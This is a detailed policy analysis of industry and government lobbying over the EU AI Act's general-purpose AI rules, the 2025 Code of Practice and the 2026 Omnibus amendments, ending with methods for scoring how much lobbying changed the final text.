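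The companies got what they wanted on independent experts. Microsoft asked negotiators to remove references to them from Parliament's text. In August 2023 the US government sent a non-paper suggesting, among other edits, that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. The final Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them and run adversarial tests, but its recitals let providers choose between internal and outside testers. This is the closest match between a documented demand and the final text. Negotiators may have had another reason, since in 2023 few outsiders had the skills to test the largest models, and even fewer had access to them.

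The companies lost on copyright. Microsoft called disclosure of training data "disproportionate and burdensome", and Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement". In the 134-page rewrite it sent to governments, Meta said the AI Act was the wrong place to regulate copyright. Negotiators kept the requirement for a public summary of training data and extended it from copyrighted material to all training content, and from generative models to all GPAI models. They also added a duty to have a copyright policy.

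Microsoft and Google also failed to narrow the labelling rules. Microsoft wanted the duty to tell people about AI content to cover only images, audio and video, and Google wanted it to cover only deepfakes. Either limit would have excluded chatbots. Article 50 of the final Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, and to mark generated text as well as images in a form that software can detect.

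The rules on energy use ended in a compromise. Google and Meta opposed reporting on environmental impact, and Microsoft preferred the narrower term "energy efficiency". The final text dropped Parliament's proposed duty to reduce and log energy consumption. Providers must still state a model's known or estimated energy use, but in documentation that authorities see only on request.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

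In October 2023 negotiators considered a tier for "very capable" foundation models, whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and might not yet be fully understood. The options included regular outside vetting and independent audits. The Future Society, an AI policy think tank, estimated that about ten providers would qualify, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Google objected that this was like regulating how a car is made instead of running crash tests. Large American companies had lobbied the EU institutions in Brussels all year, but the serious resistance to the plan came from the French and German governments.

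Mistral had several connections to the French government. Cédric O was a co-founder and shareholder through his consultancy, and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026). Corporate Europe Observatory reports that France's ethics authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues, but does not document a breach. O and Mensch both sat on the generative AI committee that Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne had set up, alongside people from Google and Meta. Mistral's representatives also met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act, just over two months after the company was founded. That summer Mistral opened a Brussels office, with O in charge of EU relations, Social Europe reported.

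In May 2026, O answered the charge that he had changed sides, testifying under oath before a French parliamentary inquiry. He said that his views had not changed "one iota" and that he had always thought Europe too fearful of innovation. He praised the EU's laws on digital services and markets, which he had negotiated as a minister, and called the original AI proposal well balanced. He opposed regulating the technology instead of its uses. His 2022 remark that Europe needed more regulation was general enough to be consistent with that position.

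However, the dates he gave the inquiry do not match the record. He said the provisions he objected to had arrived in September 2023, when he was no longer a minister. Parliament had already adopted Article 28b that June, and he helped organise an open letter attacking it the same month. The French presidency had drafted duties for general-purpose systems in the month he left office.

Mensch, who testified the day before, said instead that the Americans come out ahead, because new rules set off lobbying over how to apply them and the Americans have far more lobbyists in Brussels (Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch* (2026)). That is probably true of Brussels in general, but in the autumn of 2023 his company had a head of state's support, which Google lacked.

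In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which draws on research by LobbyControl. Those it met included Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the economy minister Robert Habeck and the digital minister Volker Wissing. In August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the cabinet's retreat at Meseberg and met the whole government. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023) dates the company's first entry in the German lobby register to 17 August, more than two months into the period LobbyControl counted.

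The German position hardened over the same months. In December 2022 Berlin had accepted a Council text that allowed for binding rules on general-purpose systems, even if it postponed them. By November 2023 it opposed binding rules on the models. Aleph Alpha's papers, which insisted on regulating applications and not models, match the later position, but Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had made the same argument, and so had the Commission in 2021. The twelve meetings show that the government heard it from a German company at the right moment, but not that they changed its decision. Andrulis called the final Act "not horrible" and earlier drafts "much worse" (MLex's *EU’s AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says*).

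### The November non-paper

France, Germany and Italy's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a two-page joint paper of 18 November, proposes more regulation than its critics suggested. It calls for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Every developer of a foundation model would have to publish a model card, a short document with details such as the number of parameters, the intended use, known limitations and the results of tests for bias and security. An AI governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. There would be no penalties at first. If developers repeatedly broke the codes and did not correct the problem, the EU could introduce sanctions after studying the failures.

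The governments said they wanted legal certainty, and wanted European companies to emerge and "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI". They also argued that the Act was meant to regulate applications. That is accurate for the 2021 proposal but less so for the Council's 2022 position, which all three governments had supported and which planned duties for general-purpose systems before anyone had chosen an application for them.

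Jascha Bareis asked in Verfassungsblog how a rule can be mandatory if nobody enforces it. He also noted that the US government had moved the other way. President Biden's executive order of 30 October required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. An anonymous Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

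The three governments also opposed a "two-tier approach", as Google had, whereas Microsoft wanted rules for the top tier only. Because Mistral had lobbied these governments, their position is evidence against the theory that Mistral was lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. The evidence is not decisive, because Microsoft may have preferred to have no binding rules at all.

Researchers and rights groups lobbied the same governments in public. On 28 November AI experts wrote to the German government that a weakened or failed Act "would be regarded as a historic failure". ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) reported that the next day Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, told the three countries not to give in to industry claims that regulation would curb innovation. There is no sign that either appeal changed the position of the German government, which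 had to weigh them against the risk of losing the whole law.

### The December deal

The final trilogue opened on 6 December, and the negotiators dealt with foundation models early. On 7 December, while talks continued, the law professor Philipp Hacker told journalists that there seemed to be a compromise on foundation models and that the Act was in better shape than anyone had expected two days earlier (Science Media Center (2023)). Arguments about police use of AI continued into the following night. This makes it less likely that negotiators simply traded concessions on one issue for concessions on the other, although no part of the deal was final until they had agreed on the whole package.

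The three governments lost on the main points, as the Act has binding duties, two tiers and fines. Parts of their paper survived in altered form. The technical documentation that providers must now keep resembles the paper's model card, and the codes of conduct became the Code of Practice. The Act also delays penalties, but for a fixed period of one year, whereas the non-paper would have allowed them only if the codes were shown to have failed.

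Parliament dropped its position that every foundation model needs risk assessment and testing. Open-source developers gained an exemption that no earlier text had offered. The exemption helped Mistral, which had released its first models with open weights, and Meta, but Hugging Face, Creative Commons and Microsoft-owned GitHub had also asked for lighter rules on open models in the summer of 2023. France and Germany hesitated over the finished text until the end of January 2024, and the ambassadors of all 27 governments approved it on 2 February.

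### Did negotiators delete most of the duties?

Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that negotiators had deleted "most of the binding obligations proposed by the Parliament" and kept only transparency rules, plus stricter duties for models above a threshold. A press release from the same campaign said general-purpose AI had been "largely exempted". These claims can be checked against each of the ten duties in the Parliament's Article 28b.

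| Duty in Article 28b | Most GPAI models | Systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|
| Find and reduce foreseeable risks, with independent experts | Deleted | Kept for systemic risks, without the experts |
| Check training data for suitability and bias | Describe the checks in the documentation | Same |
| Reach appropriate levels of performance, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity | Deleted | Evaluation and cybersecurity kept |
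| Reduce energy use and log it | State energy use in the documentation | Same |
| Technical documentation and instructions for companies that build on the model | Kept, except for open-source models | Kept |
| Quality management system | Deleted | Deleted |
| Registration in an EU database | Deleted | Replaced by notifying the Commission, which publishes a list |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Kept, in Article 50 | Kept, in Article 50 |
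| Safeguards against illegal output | Deleted | Deleted |
| Summary of copyrighted training data | Kept and widened | Kept and widened |

The campaigners are right about most models. Negotiators deleted five of the ten duties for these models and turned two more into a paragraph in the documentation. The remaining three all concern disclosure. Even here, "largely exempted" overstates the change, because every provider, including open-source developers, has copyright duties. The claim is wrong for systemic-risk models, because negotiators deleted only two of the ten duties, turned a third into a notification, and kept the most demanding ones in a narrower form.

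The campaigners' example of a deleted duty, "fundamental rights checks", also needs qualifying. Parliament wanted developers to look for risks to fundamental rights, and now only providers of systemic-risk models must do so. But the formal fundamental rights impact assessment in Parliament's text was a duty for organisations that use high-risk systems, and a smaller version of it became Article 27 of the Act.

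The comparison also leaves out provisions that negotiators added. Article 28b did not require providers to report serious incidents or have a copyright policy. Parliament's text would have had national authorities supervise the models, while the Act gives that job to the Commission. The maximum fine for a GPAI provider is 50% higher than Parliament had proposed for foundation models, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the rules were steadily weakened.

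Some of the deletions look more like corrections than others. In 2023 nobody could say what an "appropriate" level of interpretability was for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so a company could have broken that rule without knowing it. Quality management and energy metering, however, are ordinary industrial practice. Negotiators could have kept those duties without waiting for research to advance, and deleting them mainly saved developers money and effort.

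### Where the 10^25 line came from

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the October draft defined the top tier by what a model could do. DigitalEurope had complained that nobody could measure that, and the December text addressed the complaint by setting a threshold of 10^25 training operations, which the final Act also uses. Developers know how many operations a training run will take before they start, because the figure determines how many chips they need and for how long. The figure is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is, so under the Act, exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption. A provider can try to convince the Commission that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

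Five weeks before the deal, Biden's executive order had set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. The European negotiators chose a threshold ten times lower, which the Commission said at the time would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The tier came from Parliament and the Spanish presidency, and Google and the three governments opposed it. In the company papers that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes, no company asks for a computing threshold.

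The choice of threshold still mattered a great deal to the companies. The Future Society estimated that the October draft would have put about ten providers in the top tier. The December threshold covered one or two, and Meta, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha all had models below it. A government that had failed to stop the second tier could still accept one that, at least for now, left out its national start-up.

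Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took about twice the threshold amount of computing power to train, according to a rough estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how models are trained. By June 2025 Epoch had identified more than 30 models above the threshold. That year the researchers Kumar and Manning projected that there would be between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The total in December 2026 is probably well above 30, because computing power has kept getting cheaper and developers have kept using more of it.

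O raised this problem at the 2026 inquiry. He said the threshold was no burden for Mistral, which had raised plenty of money, but that training powerful models would get easier and the rule would reach small firms whatever they used the models for. A weather service studying clouds and a website offering cat videos might use the same computing power. He preferred strong duties for risky fields and for companies with very many users. He overstated the rule in saying that developers above the threshold must ask for authorisation, since the Act requires them only to notify the Commission within two weeks. His forecast that the rule would reach more firms has held up better. The Commission can raise the threshold by delegated act, without reopening the law, so the officials who supervise these developers also partly decide how many of them face the stricter duties.

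## The Code of Practice, the campaign for a delay and the 2026 amendments

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess the risks but does not list them. It also requires every provider to have a copyright policy but does not define an adequate one. The AI Office organised the Code of Practice to fill these gaps, so companies that had lost an argument in the 2023 negotiations could raise it again with the people who wrote the Code.

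### How the experts wrote it

In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to lead four working groups. The groups covered transparency and copyright, the identification of systemic risks, technical measures against those risks, and how companies should manage them internally. Kroet puts the number of participants at about 1,000, while Parliament's researchers reported nearly 1,400 for the first round. The experts published drafts of the code in November and December 2024 and in March 2025. They received between 336 and 427 submissions in each round of consultation, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

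The experts called every version provisional. In the *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they warned that a passage might be unchanged only because they had not yet worked on it. Campaigners mostly use this second draft as the baseline for measuring industry's gains, so some of the provisions they count as lost were never firm commitments.

The AI Office also invited model developers to separate workshops with the chairs of the working groups, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes. The invitation list included Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and nearly half the companies on it were American. Everyone else attended large online meetings, where they could not switch on their own microphones. They submitted questions in advance on a polling site, and officials normally took the ten with the most votes.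 Civil society groups got one workshop, after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. But Initiative Urheberrecht, a German alliance of authors' organisations, complained in *Intellectual property for all* of "inexplicable special rights" for AI providers and of deadlines that only an organisation with its own legal department could meet.

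Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other participants "heavily outweighed" the model developers. This is true by headcount. If fifteen American companies were nearly half the developers invited, a little over thirty of the almost 400 organisations were developers, or about one in twelve. But the participants did not vote on the Code. Developers could explain to a chair in person why a measure would not work, while rights groups had to hope that other people would vote for their questions.

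Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used "the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the developers-only workshops, which Caroli and Uuk also describe. Regnier's reply, as Kroet reported it, did not address whether the Code had become weaker.

By June 2025 the complaints were about the final text. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that a few leading American companies had been meeting bilaterally with the Commission and that only they had seen the latest version. Paul Nemitz had retired that year as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati worked at The Future Society, the think tank that had estimated the size of the top tier in 2023. They do not say how they knew this, but both were close to the process.

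Campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. These were the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. People who had dealt with them told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Wavestone had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several model developers. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic.

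In June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected any bidder with a vested commercial interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The outcome is unclear. In 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, listed three open inquiries concerning AI (The Brussels Times, *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*). None was about the consultants, so by then she had either closed this complaint or not opened an inquiry into it.

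### What changed between the drafts

| Measure | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination as a systemic risk | "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" on the compulsory list | Among other risks for "potential consideration" | Not on the compulsory list, but providers must look for further systemic risks themselves |
| Copyright checks on third-party data | "Copyright due diligence" on datasets | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No measure on third-party datasets |
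| Outside evaluation of systemic-risk models | Evaluators to get time, computing budget and "non-restrictive" access | Outside assessment of the risks that the provider has identified | Compulsory, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the provider can find no qualified evaluator |

Germany's lobby register shows what companies wanted at the time, because lobbyists must upload the main papers they send to ministries. The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned two-page paper, attacks the second draft. Google Germany GmbH sent it to the finance ministry on 17 February 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025). Google sent German ministries and members of the Bundestag six papers on the Code between October 2024 and February 2025, one of them 102 pages long. Microsoft sent the economics ministry its own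 two-page paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, on 10 February, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). The third draft appeared about a month later.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, asked the experts to broaden the first draft's definition of the discrimination risk (CDT, 2024). It objected to "large-scale" because harm to small minorities might not qualify, and to "illegal" because it was unclear how discrimination law applied to such models. The second draft kept discrimination on the compulsory list but added a weaker category of additional risks. Google and Microsoft then asked member states to support moving discrimination into the weaker category. Corporate Europe Observatory saw both companies' papers and found that they made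 the request in identical words. The group infers that the two competitors coordinated their positions in detail. They may instead have taken the sentence from a trade association, which would be a looser form of coordination.

In March the experts moved discrimination off the compulsory list. Providers now had to consider it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The Act provides a reason for this unrelated to lobbying, since it limits systemic risk to risks specific to those capabilities, and an old, small model that ranks job applicants can discriminate as badly as a new one. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) counters that the largest models spread existing harms on an unprecedented scale because many products are built on them, and that a recital of the Act refers to international approaches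 that count discrimination as a risk. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) also cites the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which treats biased outputs as a well-established harm.

The Act allows either reading, but the experts chose one in December and the other in March, although the Act had not changed. Comments on the draft probably persuaded them, and the two companies had asked for exactly this change. Eight current and former MEPs protested to Commissioner Virkkunen, and in July the experts partly reversed the change. Under the final Code, a provider must draw up its own list of possible systemic risks as well as assess the named ones. *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, a commentary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes this as an attempt to "split the difference". The provider must consider, among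 other things, whether a risk grows with the model's reach and whether it can spread to products built on the model. Discrimination could meet both criteria, but the provider decides whether it does.

Companies fought hardest over copyright. BusinessEurope called it the "make or break" chapter in a paper for the Swedish government, and a participant from a non-profit group told Corporate Europe Observatory that the resistance to outside evaluation was nothing by comparison. The early drafts would have made developers check the copyright status of datasets they got from others and ensure they had lawful access to protected works. Microsoft asked for two copyright measures to be deleted, arguing that they reversed the burden of proof. Google told the finance ministry that due diligence should be "subject to 'reasonable efforts'", and the third draft used "reasonable efforts" for the checks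 on third-party data. The phrase is common in contracts, and the finance ministry had no part in the drafting, so Google's paper is better evidence of what the company wanted than of how the wording got into the draft.

The final Code contains no measure on third-party datasets, which is closer to Microsoft's request than to Google's. Signatories still promise to respect rights-holders' machine-readable reservations and avoid piracy sites when they collect data from the web themselves. The companies could point to the Act, which requires a copyright policy but does not mention checking suppliers. Still, a developer can obtain pirated books through a supplier as easily as by downloading them. In its *Erste Einschätzung des finalen Code of Practice* (2025), the authors' alliance Initiative Urheberrecht also called the reliance on robots.txt, the file that tells web crawlers which pages to avoid,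 outdated and impractical. It feared that waiting for better standards would leave authors unprotected for years. Companies gained more on this measure than on the other two in the table.

The companies gained least on outside evaluation. Google told the finance ministry that compulsory third-party assessments could expose trade secrets and create bottlenecks. It also accused the drafters of reviving ideas that legislators had "debated and rejected". Google was right about this, because negotiators had removed Parliament's proposal to involve independent experts in 2023. Microsoft objected to giving evaluators free access and computing time, and preferred bug bounties and outside research after a model's release. The final Code still generally requires outside evaluation of systemic-risk models, which is stricter than the Act.

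The exceptions may prove wide, because companies release new versions of their models every few months and can often argue that the latest is about as safe as the last. In a joint letter on the third draft, CDT (2025) also pointed out that outside evaluators would assess only the risks the provider had identified, so they would miss any it left off its list. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, an assessment for the German think tank cep, found the role of outside evaluators unclear.

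Energy reporting led to a formal inquiry. In its February paper, Google had called the second draft's demand for details of energy use disproportionate. The final Code excuses providers from supplying the figures in certain circumstances, although the Act requires them. Bertuzzi's *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP, complained to the Ombudsman that this made the duty unenforceable. The Commission had told him that it could only accept or reject the Code as a whole. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026), and asked the Commission to explain why it thought it could not assess individual parts (European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).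 This was one of the three inquiries still open when she listed them.

Hardly anyone disputes the overall direction of the changes. Bitkom (2025) welcomed the final Code as simpler than the first drafts and closer to the wording of the law, though it still found the testing duties vague. Caroli and Uuk called the same Code "substantially weakened". They are right about discrimination and copyright if the final Code is compared with the second draft, but Bitkom could still complain that it asked for too much compared with the Act.

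### Who signed and who refused

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every signatory. Under the transparency chapter, signatories have 14 days to answer requests for information from companies that build on their models, according to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. They write a framework that sets out which risks they will accept, then apply it before each major decision, such as a release or a very large training run, according to the summary by ALLAI (2025), a Dutch group that promotes responsible AI.

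OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha all signed the code. Google also signed, after remarking that the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals than where it began" (Brussels Signal, *Unlike Meta, Google signs EU AI Code of Practice*, 2025). It remained worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the rest harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" (Stieffatre, *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*).

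Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote on 18 July that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act (RTTNews' *Meta Rejects EU AI Code, Calling It Regulatory Overreach* (2025)). Kaplan had already called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" on 4 February, when it was in its second draft, as Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"* (2025) reported. Corporate Europe Observatory understood Meta's position as a threat not to sign without significant changes, while Nemitz and Oueslati took it as a decision already made. If it was a threat, Meta got many of the changes it wanted but still did not sign.

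Nemitz and Oueslati blame the Commission for giving such threats weight. They argue that some officials wanted to look friendly to innovation and calm relations with Washington, so they judged the Code's success by whether the big companies signed it. A civil society participant similarly told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign". On this account, the experts could make concessions to a company without agreeing with it. The threats had limited force, though, because a provider outside the Code has more work to do to satisfy the Commission.

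### Washington's letter and the call to stop the clock

The American government pressed the EU at the same time. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned at the Paris AI summit that Europe's rules could "kill" the technology, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined American technology companies. In late April Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission, calling the Code excessively burdensome and urging a pause in implementing the Act. Kroet reported that a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving the letter.

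The letter came too late to affect the changes on discrimination and due diligence in the third draft, which had appeared in March. It could have influenced the last revision, which dropped the measure on third-party datasets, but so could the developers' own meetings with the Commission. Nobody has published evidence that companies supplied the arguments in the letter or in the American non-paper of 2022. The drafters had planned to finish the Code in May, and Caroli and Uuk attribute the delay partly to criticism from American companies and the Trump administration.

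A European campaign for a pause became public that summer. On 30 June, 33 start-up founders and investors wrote that the Code was "incomplete" and that companies could not comply with rules that did not yet exist in workable form. On 3 July the chief executives of 46 European companies, including Mistral's Arthur Mensch, asked the EU to "stop the clock" and delay the duties for high-risk systems and GPAI models by two years. The Commission replied the next day that there would be no pause.

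The founders' argument was stronger for high-risk systems than for models. The standards that would tell a maker of recruitment software how to comply were running late, and nobody had produced a substitute. Model developers had their Code a week after the chief executives wrote, and Mistral signed it within weeks of asking for the delay, but the Code came only about three weeks before the developers' duties began. Caroli and Uuk answered that the duties had been public since mid-2024 and that the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. They added that many of the companies had already published their own safety frameworks, and that the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched industry best practice.

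### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing part of the Act after all. Its Digital Omnibus package contained two bills. One would amend the EU's data laws, including the GDPR, its general law on personal data. The other would amend the AI Act so that the high-risk duties started once standards were available, with a latest start date for each group of systems. Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates, and adopted the AI bill in June 2026.

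| Duties | Start under the 2024 Act | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as sorting job applications | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| GPAI models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce the GPAI duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

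The chief executives had asked for a delay of 24 months. They got 16 months for one group of high-risk systems, 12 for the other and none for GPAI models. The amendments also made the AI Office, instead of national authorities, responsible for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model.

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's two proposals, article by article, with the companies' published demands. They concluded that Big Tech had shaped the proposals, with help from the Trump administration and the European far right. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* presents the accusation alongside responses from companies.

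The comparison is useful because it ties a named company to a particular clause, which a count of meetings cannot do. But it leaves out lobbying that failed, which makes the companies look more powerful than they were. Anyone who starts from the proposal and looks for companies that wanted each change will find the delay to the high-risk rules and count it as a success for industry. They will miss the same companies' demand for a GPAI pause in the July letter, because the proposal contains no such clause. Another example is Meta, which still asked for a revision of the Code, the GPAI guidelines and the transparency templates in its German register entry, last updated on 29 June 2026 (Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2026)).

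A fairer test would list everything the companies had requested before November 2025 and count how much of it appeared in the proposals. It would also need to consider who else wanted the same changes. European manufacturers had more to gain than Google from a delay to the high-risk rules, which burden the firms that make and use finished products, and the late standards gave the Commission its own reason for a delay. Because a delay is such an obvious request, a match proves little. A match would be much stronger evidence if a company had proposed an unusual exception in some detail and the Commission had then adopted it, and the two groups' article-by-article method is most useful for clauses of that kind. The comparison also covers only the proposals, so it cannot show what Parliament and Council changed before June, such as replacing the conditional deadlines with fixed ones.

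### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office began with the mildest of its new powers, requests for information. Its questions to companies covered copyright, where the final Code is least demanding. The Act's duty to have a copyright policy is wider than the Code's chapter on it, so the AI Office can in principle ask a developer about data from third parties even though the Code no longer mentions it. Developers outside the Code are more exposed. Meta has to show that its own arrangements satisfy the Act without relying on any of the Code's chapters, and xAI has to do the same for copyright and transparency.

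Any fine is still some way off. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the provider can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Act leaves the detailed procedure and the safeguards for companies to an implementing act, which was still a draft in autumn 2026. Such rules usually set how long a company has to reply and how much of the Commission's file it may see, so lawyers and lobbyists will read the draft closely. When setting a fine, the Commission must also take into account any commitments the provider made under the Code, which gives signatories some protection even if they have broken the rules.

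## Which industry arguments changed the rules

AI companies attacked the GPAI rules with much the same arguments that the chemical industry had used against REACH twenty years earlier. Some parts of both laws later became softer, while others stayed the same or became stricter. A change that follows an argument may have another cause, and political scientists have two standard ways of looking for a link between arguments and changes.

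### Tracing a change and scoring an outcome

Researchers use process-tracing to follow a single change through documents and interviews, establishing what a group wanted, how it reached the decision-makers, how they reacted and what then happened to the text. Rasmussen (2012), in *The Influence of Interest Groups in the European Parliament*, used 144 interviews to follow four EU laws. Occasionally one document is enough to show where a change came from. Rasmussen became interested in the subject at a committee meeting where a member had tabled an amendment and forgotten to delete the logo of the company that drafted it.

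The evidence connecting a lobbying request to a rule change is usually incomplete. Negotiators dropped the independent experts from the GPAI rules after Microsoft had asked them to, but nobody has published a note in which a negotiator explains why. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, warns that researchers who require evidence for every step will take missing evidence as proof that lobbying had no influence. He therefore expects process-tracing to understate influence.

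The second method, preference attainment, compares the final rule with what each group wanted, without examining how the decision came about. It can pick up the effects of private lobbying. But it also counts luck as influence, for instance when a government wanted the same thing for its own reasons, so Dür expects it to overstate influence. He recommends using both methods together.

Researchers can also ask participants who had influence, but most have a reason to exaggerate it or play it down. Dür notes that in trade policy, campaigners and business lobbyists each complained about the other's power. Margot Wallström, the environment commissioner during the first fight over REACH, recalled "a very intensive lobby campaign" aimed at national governments, according to CorpWatch's *Chemicals*. Cefic, Dow and Bayer denied trying to kill the law.

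Counting press reports has a similar weakness. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* identified 249 instances of corporate capture in 100 articles about the AI Act trilogues and three international AI summits. The count measures what journalists reported, which can include tactics that failed.

To score an outcome, a researcher places three things on a scale of strictness: the baseline (B), the group's demand (D) and the final rule, or outcome (O). The share of the distance that the rule moved towards the demand is:

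share = (B − O) ÷ (B − D)

A result of 0 means that the rule did not move, 1 means that the group got what it asked for, and a negative number means that the rule moved the other way. Dür and colleagues use a version without the division, in which a group's score is its distance from the baseline minus its distance from the outcome:

score = |D − B| − |D − O|

One example is a law on tyre noise. On a scale from 0 (no new limits) to 100 (the strictest limit), manufacturers wanted 0 and environmental groups wanted 100. Without the law, the outcome would have been 0. A Commission official placed the actual result at 75, so the manufacturers scored −75 and the environmental groups +75.

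### Five duties and two baselines

The table below applies both formulas to five duties for GPAI developers. A score of 0 means no binding duty, and 10 means the strictest version in either Parliament's text or the final Act. Industry's demand is scored 0 for every duty because companies such as Aleph Alpha wanted the law to cover only applications. The scores are rough judgements.

| Duty | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act | Share won, from Parliament's text | Points won or lost, from the 2021 proposal |
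|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and reduce risks | 10 | 4 | 60% | −4 |
| Involve independent experts | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Limit and report energy use | 10 | 3 | 70% | −3 |
| Document the model for authorities and for firms that build on it | 10 | 8 | 20% | −8 |
| Publish a summary of training data | 6 | 10 | −67% | −10 |
| All five | 46 | 25 | 46% | −25 |

Risk assessment gets a 4 because the duty was kept only for systemic-risk models. Energy gets a 3 because developers must report how much energy they use but need not reduce it. Documentation loses two points for the open-source exemption. The training-data summary started at 6 because Parliament's version covered only copyrighted material used to train generative models.

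Measured from Parliament's text, companies won 21 of the 46 points they wanted. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no GPAI rules, so it scores 0 on every line, the same as the companies' demand. Measured from this proposal, the share can't be calculated because it would require dividing by zero, but the points formula gives a loss of 25. In the data that Dür and colleagues collected, 36 per cent of business groups wanted exactly what would have applied without a law, so the best score they could get was also zero.

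The 4 for risk assessment is the most debatable score. It could be a 1 if we count models, because nearly all of them escape the duty, or a 7 if we count users, because the largest models probably have most of the users. The companies' total share would then be 52 or 39 per cent, respectively. They come out ahead either way, but changing the baseline turns their gain into a loss. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) finds a similar pattern in EU data, where the results depend much more on whether researchers use the no-law baseline than on how they build it into the formula.

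The demand is uncertain too. DigitalEurope said in 2023 that it could accept transparency standards for foundation models. If its demand on documentation was 5 rather than 0, its share on that line doubles to 40 per cent, although the law is the same. It also gains two points against the 2021 proposal, which would imply that it wanted more regulation than the Commission did. More probably, it accepted transparency because some rule was coming. A lobbyist's stated position may be tactical, and a moderate one makes the lobbyist look more successful.

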